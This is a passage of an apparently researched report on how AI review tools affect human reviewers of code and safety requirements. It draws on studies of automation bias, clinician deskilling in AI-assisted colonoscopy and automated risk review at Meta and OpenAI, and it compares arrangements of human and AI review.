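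Two randomised trials at Meta showed one way AI can slow reviewers down. The company had built a system that reads a reviewer's comment and suggests a fix to the code's author. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviewers took longer when they were shown these fixes, because they felt responsible for checking them as well as the author's code. Meta then collapsed the fixes for reviewers, who could still open them, and the delay disappeared. A requirements checker that proposes new wording for every defect could slow reviewers in the same way.

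Developers accept AI suggestions less readily in some settings than they did in Tufano's experiment. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. More than 95% of the AI agents' comments concerned improvements or defects, while human reviewers also asked questions to understand the code, discussed testing and passed on knowledge. Adopting a code suggestion is a bigger step than keeping a comment in a review, which may explain part of the gap between this 16.6% and the 89% in Tufano's experiment. Tufano's participants also had no stake in the programs they reviewed and would never have to maintain them.

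Reviewers tend to like AI help, though some notice its effect on their attention. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) watched ten professionals at the Swedish company WirelessCar review two pull requests each. An LLM started one review with a summary and a list of possible problems, and in the other it only answered questions. Most reviewers preferred to get the list first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. One worried about focusing on the LLM's points and missing something else. Another guessed that a team that now missed ten problems might miss only two with such a tool. The study did not count defects, so it doesn't show which of them was right.

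People who already knew the code were more inclined to ask the LLM only when they needed it. If other reviewers share these preferences, those who know the system least will rely most on an AI's list, and they are also the least able to tell what the list leaves out.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, the largest and most recent study of opinions. Of those who answered the question, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% thought it had reduced it. 68% said they reviewed faster, while 11% said they were slower. 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards larger matters, such as a program's design and purpose.

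That last figure, unlike Skitka's simulator results, supports the argument that a tool frees reviewers for harder problems. But a shift in attention may not improve results, and reviewers in the same survey also reported strain. Since AI began writing much of the code, 47% have more often felt that a review was less thorough than they wanted, while 19% have felt this less often. More than half found reviewing more draining than before. Developers who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume. Newman and colleagues think that heavy workloads probably drive people to use AI, rather than AI use adding to workloads.

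These complaints are mostly about AI as an author. It produces more and larger changes, often for people who can't explain them. Requirements reviewers will face the same problem if engineers start to generate specifications with LLMs, since the nurse will have to read more before reaching the alarm section.

Some signs outside the survey suggest that human reviewers are paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed open-source projects in AI research and development, and found that people made fewer review comments per thousand lines of code than in early 2024. The decline also affected changes that showed no sign of AI authorship. The paper treats the decline only as suggestive, because fewer comments could mean that the code had fewer faults.

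Developers' belief that AI improves their reviews is weak evidence that it does. Broccia and colleagues cite research on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which developers felt much more efficient, but measurements showed no consistent gain. Reviewers are in a worse position than programmers to judge their own work, because they seldom learn what they missed, while programmers at least see whether the program runs.

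### The experiment that is missing

In the experiments on inspection, tracing and code review, people with a machine's help did not simply add its findings to their own. Students with ChatGPT scored below students working alone. Students with the best trace matrices discarded real links. Developers found half of the planted problems with or without GPT-4's review, although that review had already identified 42% of them. So a buyer can't calculate what a tool and its reviewers will find together from their separate recall rates.

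Reviewers in these experiments didn't share a single bias that training could correct. Tufano's developers accepted nearly everything the AI reported, whereas the students who vetted heavily in Dekhtyar's study rejected too much, possibly because mistakes had different consequences. A developer can leave an unnecessary comment on a program with little harm, but a student correcting a matrix had to decide whether each link was right.

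No published experiment appears to have tested professionals reviewing real safety requirements with a current model. The closest experiments used students, video games, small programs, and models that companies have since replaced. None tested whether an AI's report makes a reviewer more or less likely to notice a missing condition, which is the most important question for the pump.

Such an experiment would need a lot of people. Suppose reviewers working alone notice 50% of the missing conditions, and an AI's report lowers this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, researchers would need nearly 400 observations in each group, where each observation records whether one reviewer noticed one condition. If each document had ten missing conditions, that would mean about 40 reviewers in each group. The researchers would need more in practice, since a reviewer who notices one condition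 is more likely to notice others. Tufano and colleagues invited 82 developers and could use the reviews of 29, and nurses and safety engineers would be harder to recruit.

Models also change faster than researchers can publish. Broccia's paper appeared in August 2026, 15 months after the students had used ChatGPT. Tufano's third condition suggests a way round this. The researchers wrote the "AI" review themselves, so they controlled what it contained, much as Skitka had decided which events the cockpit aid would leave out. A study of requirements could likewise give reviewers a report that lists 60% or 95% of the known defects and always omits the closed door. Its findings would describe how people respond to a report of a given quality, so they would remain useful after the next model came out.

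## How do organisations come to bypass or lose their expert reviewers?

A company that buys an AI tool can change who reviews and for how long, which researchers decide beforehand when they test one. It may let AI output skip expert review altogether, or keep the experts but give them less time. Even if it does neither, its experts may slowly lose their skill because the tool now does the work they used to practise on.

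### Documents that nobody reviewed

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small drug maker in Livonia, Michigan, provides a well-documented example of bypassing expert review. It made homeopathic products sold for shingles and genital herpes. During an FDA inspection in October 2025, the owner said that the company used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to help it comply with FDA rules. According to FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), the company had used AI to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. American drug makers must have a quality unit that reviews such documents, but Purolea had not reviewed them.

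The inspectors also found that Purolea had distributed its products without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes products that meet their specification. The owner replied that she had not known the law required this, because the AI agent had never told her.

This was an omission error, and it was harder to avoid than those in the cockpit experiments because the owner had to know that there was a rule to look up, whereas the students in the simulator could have looked at the gauge. Checking the AI's documents line by line might not have helped either, because the missing procedure wasn't in them. FDA told the company that if it resumed production, an authorised member of the quality unit would have to review and clear anything an AI agent produced. That works only if the reviewer knows what a complete set of documents contains. *FDA warns firm for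 inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Kalie Richardson, a lawyer who thought that nobody at Purolea knew enough to see that the AI was wrong. Richardson did not think FDA objected to AI drafting as such.

The Purolea case is weak evidence that AI displaces experts, because nothing in the letter suggests that the company ever had any. The inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and a loading door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The company released products without testing them for microbes. It also accepted its suppliers' test certificates without establishing that they were reliable, a similar failure to check that involved no AI. A company this careless might well have skipped process validation even without AI. The letter does not report harm to any customer.

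AI may still have made a difference by letting the company produce its paperwork without hiring anyone who understood it. A small firm normally learns about process validation from such a person. A pump maker with a good review team could have the same gap in expertise on a single subject. If it designs its first pump for home use and nobody on the team has nursed patients at home, an LLM can write a plausible section on home use, and nobody will notice what is missing.

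Unreviewed AI-written safety documents may be fairly common. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports a survey by Tradesafe, a company that sells safety equipment. Only 23% of the safety professionals surveyed said that such documents got an independent review, and 36% of workers had come across ones with faults such as outdated requirements or missing steps. The survey is poor evidence that AI made things worse, since the article gives no comparable figures for human-written documents.

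### Fast drafts and short schedules

A company with good reviewers is more likely to cut their time than to dismiss them. Suppose the pump's engineers used to spend 30 working days writing the specification, and the reviewers then spent ten days reviewing it, a quarter of the schedule. If an LLM cuts the drafting to three days, the same review takes up ten days out of 13, or 77%. The review is now the obvious place to save time, and a manager may well ask why checking the document takes three times as long as writing it.

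Organisations can lose checks that used to happen during writing when they have an LLM draft their requirements. An engineer who writes an alarm requirement by hand has to decide how loud the alarm should be, and may ring a ward to ask. Someone there may mention that closed doors muffle the sound. An LLM's draft can include a volume that nobody has thought about, which leaves reviewers with more to check.

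Faster drafting also tends to produce more drafts. If a new specification arrives every three days, a reviewer who needs ten days for each must either read more than three times as fast or let a queue build up. A queue is much easier for other people to notice than less careful reading. Many of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed had felt this kind of strain since AI began writing much of their code.

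The finished specification doesn't show how long anyone spent on it. If the nurse has only an hour to spend on it instead of a day, the alarm section may lack a sentence about the nurses' station but still look complete to later readers. Hurried human writing often contains misspellings, mismatched numbers and gaps marked "to be decided", which show it was rushed, but an LLM's draft is tidy from the start.

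Experience can mislead the manager too. Suppose shorter reviews let through one extra dangerous defect in every ten projects, and one in five of those defects causes a recognised incident within two years. Each project then has a 2% chance of producing such an incident, and the chance of at least one across five projects is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 10%. About nine in ten managers would therefore see no incident, conclude that the shorter review was good enough, and might cut it again.

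Those numbers are invented, and a sensible manager could instead spend the saved drafting time on a longer review. Fagan's warning about deadlines suggests that this won't happen by default.

### Automated reviews at Meta and OpenAI

Meta planned to use AI for up to 90% of its risk assessments, according to internal documents that NPR described in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). For years, staff had assessed new features for risks such as privacy violations and harm to children, and product teams could not launch a feature without their approval. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then verifies that it has met these requirements. People can still review a project, for instance when it involves new risks,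 but the product team decides whether to ask them.

Meta told NPR that the change would streamline decisions, that it was automating only low-risk ones and auditing them, and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Katie Harbath, who had worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI, with human checks on it. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that their employer does not judge them mainly on privacy. According to Allyn and Bond, Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking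 and missed significant risks.

Meta's plan depends on product teams recognising which projects are novel. Its system starts from a team's answers to a questionnaire, whereas the AI in the Swedish breast screening trial scored the scans themselves, and a radiologist still read every one. A team can report only the risks it has thought of. If a form asked the person who wrote the pump's alarm requirement whether it created any new hazard, they would honestly answer no, and the requirement would never reach the nurse. Meta's audits could catch such cases if the auditors assess some projects from scratch, but would catch far fewer if they only check that each decision follows from the team's answers.

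Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers' code* (2026), a summary of an article in The New Stack, reports that every code change by an OpenAI engineer now goes through an automated security review, which can block the change without human intervention. Based on its tests, OpenAI rated its review models "superhuman" at judging both correctness and security.

A tool that can only block changes is safer than one that can approve them. It may delay good work, but it cannot let through anything that people would have stopped, unless they start to treat the lack of a block as approval and read less carefully. Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI, argues that automated review moves people's attention from the code to earlier discussions about intent and design. For a pump, a nurse is most useful in those discussions, so the shift could be worthwhile if the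 company allows enough time for them.

Neither report gives defect counts from before and after the change. NPR described a plan and the first two months of its rollout, and its sources predicted harm but had not measured any.

### Bainbridge's argument about practice

Meta expects people to handle the difficult cases, but people may become worse at that once a machine handles the rest. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in 1983. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* discusses industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator watched, ready to take over if something went wrong.

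To take over from an automated system, an operator has to understand how the plant behaves. People learn this by running the plant and seeing what happens, and they can recall it quickly only if they use it often. An operator who only watches gets no such practice. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, because without practical exercises people understand little of it and remember even less. Yet operators take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which calls for more skill than usual.

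The loss of skill does not show in the first generation of operators, because they learned their trade before the computer arrived. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

Some of this does not apply well to requirements. A plant operator may have minutes to act, while a reviewer who has forgotten something can spend a day looking it up. But Bainbridge also described manual operators coming into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A reviewer gets a similar feel for the pump by reading the whole specification. Someone who reads only the 60 requirements that the tool reported doesn't get it, and so has little chance of noticing that nothing in the document covers who hears the alarm.

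Plants often made operators fill in a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer can likewise tick "read" beside each of 400 requirements without taking them in. Bainbridge preferred to have operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. The most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would hardly ever have to intervene.

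### Endoscopists who got used to AI

Bainbridge drew on studies of plant operators and pilots. The best-known evidence that AI has the same effect on experts comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors are usually judged on their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera moves.

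*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors performed without AI once they had become used to it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021 that came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

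The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

A change in attention is a more plausible explanation than lost skill, because people with decades of practice seem unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while AI was looking for growths. If that habit persists on days without AI, doctors' performance would drop even though they could still recognise adenomas.

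The study was not randomised, and the centres' intake of patients changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. The doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the type that matters most, per examination in both periods, but there were too few to support a firm conclusion.

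In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more favourable interpretation, which they call "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort watching for growths and more on exposing every fold of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions.

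### Later studies that found no loss

Two other studies did not find the same decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years after it had installed AI in half its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it. The study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection without AI improved among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas and did not change significantly among the others.

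*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, called this reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system. (The editorial also wrongly states that the Polish decline was largest among less experienced doctors; all 19 were highly experienced.) Doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could conceal a loss of skill.

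*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, raises a different worry, that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. It points out that doctors working without AI found significantly more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The study did not assign patients to rooms at random, so the rooms without AI may have received more patients with cancer. If the letter is right, AI drew doctors' attention away from serious findings, much as a reviewer might correct ten vague words and miss the closed door.

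*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of whether a loss of skill lasts. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

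| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group ended significantly better or worse than it started. The apparent lasting gain in the inexperienced doctors' final rate of 36.3% almost disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination, because the three with the lowest starting rates did few examinations in the final phase.

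For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a plausible range from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, so the Norwegian data are evidence against a lasting loss of that size, although the two studies measured slightly different things. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors still used AI on other days while their unaided work was being measured. But the Japanese centre also used AI in some rooms and not in others, and found no decline, so this can't be the whole explanation.

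There is little evidence that experienced experts lose skill from using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish one. Many clinicians still worry about it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

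Losing an unaided skill may also be harmless if the AI is always on. The US Veterans Health Administration randomly chose which of its facilities would receive AI for colonoscopy. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with AI and fell slightly from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without it. Whatever the AI did to their habits, doctors found more adenomas with it, but not more sessile serrated lesions, which look different from ordinary adenomas and are harder to spot.

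No tool has yet been shown to find missing conditions reliably in a requirements review, so the nurse has to look for the closed door without help every time, even if the tool is good at finding vague words. Losing that skill would affect reviews immediately. But the tool may not cause such a loss, because spotting a vague word like "promptly" is a different skill from picturing a night shift to notice a missing condition, and a reviewer could lose the first and keep the second. The danger is greater if people learn the second skill by practising the first, which is most likely for beginners.

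### Who will train the next reviewers?

Beginners gain the most from AI while using it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that less experienced doctors detected more adenomas with AI. The paper does not establish whether doctors who train with AI become competent without it, and identifies this as the priority question for future research.

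The seven inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian study did not get worse, but they did not get clearly better either, although an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases. AI may have held back their learning, or they may have had little left to learn, since Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates levelled off after about 300 colonoscopies. The study had no comparison group of beginners who never used AI, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, and three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. Students in Broccia and colleagues' study seemed to learn requirements inspection more slowly if they began with ChatGPT, which is some evidence for the first explanation, but that result also has problems.

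Jason Dominitz, who led the veterans' study, asked whether trainees will learn to look for the AI's green boxes instead of polyps. A trainee requirements reviewer could similarly learn which problems the tool tends to report and come to think that only those are defects.

Older professions have also feared losing skills, and sometimes the fear proved unfounded. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can deal with many of those complications. Requirements tools may improve in the same way and eventually find missing conditions better than people do. But surgeons could see whether a patient recovered,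 while a company that lets its reviewers' skills fade in the expectation of better tools may not find out for years whether the tools became good enough.

A review team would find some kinds of expertise harder to replace than others. The nurse knows about closed doors from working on a ward, and will keep that knowledge whatever software the pump maker buys. If the company stops inviting nurses, it loses its contact with the ward, but it can invite one again next year. The safety engineer is harder to replace. Much of the job is knowing which questions to ask and turning what a nurse mentions in passing into a requirement. People learn to do this by reading whole specifications beside someone who already can. Junior engineers often start with the simple defects, which are the ones a company gives to the tool first.

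This kind of loss would take years to appear. If 10% of a company's experienced reviewers leave each year, about half of those who learned the work without AI will still be there after seven years. They can still catch what the tool misses, so a two-year trial would show good results. The company would not find out what its newer reviewers can do until the older ones had gone, and by then few people would be left to teach them.

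Lost skill can also make the tool look better than it is. In the months after the Polish centres introduced AI, the detection rate was 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it, so the AI seemed to add about three points. Before it arrived, the same doctors' rate had been 28.4%. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance, but Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened. For a fair comparison, a pump maker should measure how many defects its reviewers find before it installs the tool.

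## Which arrangement of people and AI finds the most defects?

A pump maker with both an AI tool and a nurse on its review team must decide who reads the specification first and who sees whose findings. It could let the AI review the document alone, or run the AI first and give the nurse its report. The nurse and the AI could also work independently, with someone merging their lists, or the nurse could go first and then ask the AI what the list leaves out. The most cautious option is to give the AI only clerical work, such as checking numbering and cross-references, and leave the search for defects to people.

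### The break-even condition

When the AI goes first, it finds a share *R* of the defects, and the person who reads its report finds a share *s* of the ones it missed. If the same person would find a share *h* working alone, running the AI first is an improvement only if

*R* + (1 − *R*)*s* > *h*

This assumes the person keeps every real defect on the AI's list. People usually discard some, as Dekhtyar's students did with correct links. If they discard 15%, the first term falls to 0.85*R*.

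A tool with higher recall than the person meets the condition even if the person finds nothing more. In the pump example, the tool finds 75% of the defects and the nurse alone would find 30%. Real tools may meet it too, since Claude Opus 4.7's 33% recall on the space station requirements is comparable with people's.

But the condition can hold for defects as a whole and fail for the dangerous ones. If a tool never finds a certain kind of defect, *R* is zero for that kind, and the condition becomes *s* > *h*. The nurse would then have to find more of these defects after reading the AI's report than without it, but the experiments on automation bias suggest the nurse would find fewer. In the earlier pump example, the AI-first review finds 31 defects instead of 12, but the nurse catches only one of the ten defects that the tool misses, instead of four.

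A tool that finds only a few of the requirements that misstate the need behind them doesn't help much. Claude Opus 4.7 found at most 11% of such defects in the space station requirements. If a person working alone would find 30% of them, that person would have to find at least 21% of the ones the AI missed, after reading its report, for the two together to reach 30%.

Independent review keeps the tool's report from narrowing the person's search. If someone who hasn't seen the report finds a share *u* of the defects the tool missed, independent review finds an extra (1 − *R*)(*u* − *s*) of all defects compared with AI-first review. For the pump, that is 0.25 × (0.40 − 0.10), or 7.5% of the defects, the same three as before. It requires a full reading by the nurse. The advantage disappears if the report prompts people to look further, as comments from an earlier review sometimes did in the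 experiment by Spadini and others.

### Siddique's model

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models hazard analysis and gives formulas for every arrangement except AI alone. It measures quality as recall, the share of all safety issues that the analysis finds. Siddique assumes that a person working alone finds 85% of the issues and the AI 65%.

Siddique calls AI-first the unexamined default and argues that four things weaken the person's search. The AI's categories narrow what the person thinks of, which leaves 80% of the possible problems within reach. Checking the AI's findings takes 70% of the person's effort, so only 30% goes into searching. The person also doubts findings that the AI did not report and keeps 70% of them. Finally, managers see how fast the AI is and cut the available time to 60%. Siddique multiplies all of these by the person's normal recall:

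*s* = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.086

So someone who would find 85% of the issues alone finds less than 9% of those the AI missed.

| Arrangement | Formula | With Siddique's numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first, then a person | *R* + (1 − *R*)*s* | 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 | 68% |
| Both independently | 1 − *ρb* − (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *R*) | 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.15<sup>3</sup> × 0.35 | 88% |
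| AI for clerical work only | *h*(1 − *εδ*) | 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) | 84% |
| A person first, then AI | *h* + (1 − *h*)*a*(1 − *r*)*R* | 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 | 90% |

In the independent arrangement, *k* is the number of people. With weight *ρ*, they and the AI share a weakness and all miss the issue with probability *b*. Otherwise, the issue escapes only if each of them misses it separately. In the clerical arrangement, *ε* is the chance that a task that looked clerical needed safety judgement, and *δ* is the share of issues this affects. In the person-first arrangement, *r* is how much seeing the person's list narrows the AI's search, and *a* is the share of the AI's new findings that the person accepts.

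Siddique concludes that the same tool can improve or degrade an analysis depending on how people use it. That may be right, but the percentages are not evidence for it, because Siddique describes them as illustrative and says they do not come from measurements of safety work. Some of the results are also internally inconsistent.

With these numbers, AI-first matches the person alone once the AI's recall reaches 0.84, not 0.74 as Siddique states. The 0.84 comes from solving the break-even condition for *R*, which gives Siddique's own formula, (*h* − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*). At a recall of 0.74, AI-first would find only 76% of the issues, nine percentage points fewer than the person alone.

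The 88% for independent review comes from three people and an AI, while the baseline of 85% is one person. With one person, the formula gives 84%. That is impossible, because the merged list contains everything the person found. The error arises because the formula counts shared weaknesses against the team but not against the person working alone. If they applied to both, the lone person would find about 78%, and adding the AI would be a real gain of seven points. With three people, setting the AI's recall to zero still gives 87.8%, so nearly all of the published result comes from the extra people. (Three people who all read the AI's report first would find 73%.)

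Siddique says that time pressure affects the person's initial analysis in the person-first arrangement, but leaves it out of the formula. If people keep 85% of their normal recall under pressure, the figure Siddique suggests for independent review, the calculated recall falls from 90% to 81%. If they keep only 60%, as Siddique assumes for AI-first, it falls to 67%, one percentage point below AI-first. The ranking of person-first as best and AI-first as worst therefore depends on assuming that managers cut the time for AI-first but not for person-first.

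The assumed loss of attention also looks too large. Siddique assumes that, even without time pressure, reviewers keep only 17% of their normal ability to find what the AI missed. With an aid, Skitka's students kept about 61% of that ability, and Alberdi's mammogram readers kept 46% to 61%, depending on whether cancers that were probably invisible are counted. With losses of that size and no time pressure, AI-first would find 79% to 83% of the issues. That is still below 85%, but it is a much milder warning.

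The assumption that people find 85% matters even more. The following figures use 30%, the median for published inspections, for one person and Claude Opus 4.7's 33% for the AI, with Siddique's other values and no time pressure:

| Arrangement | Defects found |
|---|---|
| AI for clerical work only | 30% |
| AI alone | 33% |
| AI first, then a person | 36% |
| A person first, then AI | 41% |
| Both independently | 53% |

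The two recall figures come from different documents, and the 53% is a best case in which the person and the AI miss defects independently of each other and nobody loses a finding when merging the lists. If the person accepts only 70% of the AI's additional findings, as in the person-first arrangement, the 53% falls to 46%. The remaining five-point gap between independent and person-first review exists only because the AI has seen the person's list, so it disappears if the tool runs on the document alone first. (In the trial by Everett and colleagues, seeing the doctor's answers raised the share of sampled cases in which the AI's recommended next steps included all of the doctor's from 24% to 52%.)

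With these inputs, AI-first review finds more defects than the person alone, even with losses as heavy as Siddique's. The model gives reason for concern where people are much better than the tool at finding a type of defect, which may be true of missing conditions but probably isn't true of vague words.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Independent and person-first review both depend on people forming their own view before the AI can influence it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

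Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs "cognitive forcing functions" because they interrupt quick judgements and push people to think. They found no significant difference between the three, so the results below combine them.

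| | No AI | AI answer shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient chosen, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient chosen when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong, but people working without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall scores were the same with and without forcing. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited more from them. A company that adds such a step should therefore expect some reviewers to treat it as a formality.

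Experts respond somewhat differently. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after giving their own. When the AI reported a finding, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second 65%. But the two groups were almost equally accurate (91% and 90%), and deciding before seeing the AI's answers took no longer.

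The radiologists who decided first hardly used the AI, changing only 70 of 10,560 answers and about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's. Many of the AI's reports were wrong, so the 5% doesn't directly measure how often they accepted good suggestions. But if the acceptance rate in Siddique's person-first formula were 5% instead of 70%, the result would drop from 90% to 85.3%, barely above the person alone. Tufano's developers, in contrast, kept 89% of what GPT-4 reported. Requirements reviewers may be closer to the developers, since accepting a defect they had overlooked only adds to their list, whereas a radiologist had to reverse an answer.

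People can even do better when they see the AI's analysis first. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in doctors' total scores, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was at least as good as the doctors, so its influence usually helped.

In all three experiments, the AI was on average at least as accurate as the people, and deciding first did not raise overall accuracy, although it helped when the AI was wrong. None of these tests involved an open-ended search. Fogliato's radiologists worked through a list of 33 findings, so they could not forget to consider one, whereas a nurse reading the alarm requirement has no list that includes "closed door". The experiment on rare cancers is a closer match, and it better supports reading first because people missed fewer cancers overall when they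 searched before seeing the computer's marks.

### When a person makes a good tool worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

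People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were stronger than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, and with the AI they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. They were 81% accurate at classifying birds, and with the AI they reached 90%. This is likely because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

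If this holds for requirements, a nurse should be able to improve the AI's findings about ward practice but might well worsen its findings about contradictory numbers. It therefore makes sense to decide who, if anyone, can overrule the tool based on the kind of defect.

The average loss of 0.23 does not apply directly to a review. Most of these experiments asked for a choice between fixed options, and in over 95% of the systems the person made the final decision, so they could replace the AI's correct answer with a wrong one. A review can keep the defects reported by both the person and the AI. A person who finds nothing new then doesn't lower recall, as long as they can't remove the AI's real findings. Precision is lower, however, because false reports from both are kept too. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the work in advance. Their combined result was slightly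 positive but could be due to chance.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies and found that only ten of the 74 papers included an experiment that told participants whether they had been right. When participants got the AI's explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although that estimate is uncertain and could be zero. No experiment directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain the result.

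Requirements reviewers rarely learn what they missed, and explanations were associated with worse results for people in that position. Berger and colleagues also note that combining people and AI reliably beats either alone when researchers collect their judgements independently and merge them statistically. That supports keeping the two searches separate, at least until reviewers have been able to learn where the tool fails.

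### The case for AI alone

Vaccaro's results raise the possibility that a company should remove the human reviewer when the AI is better than the person and the person makes the AI's results worse.

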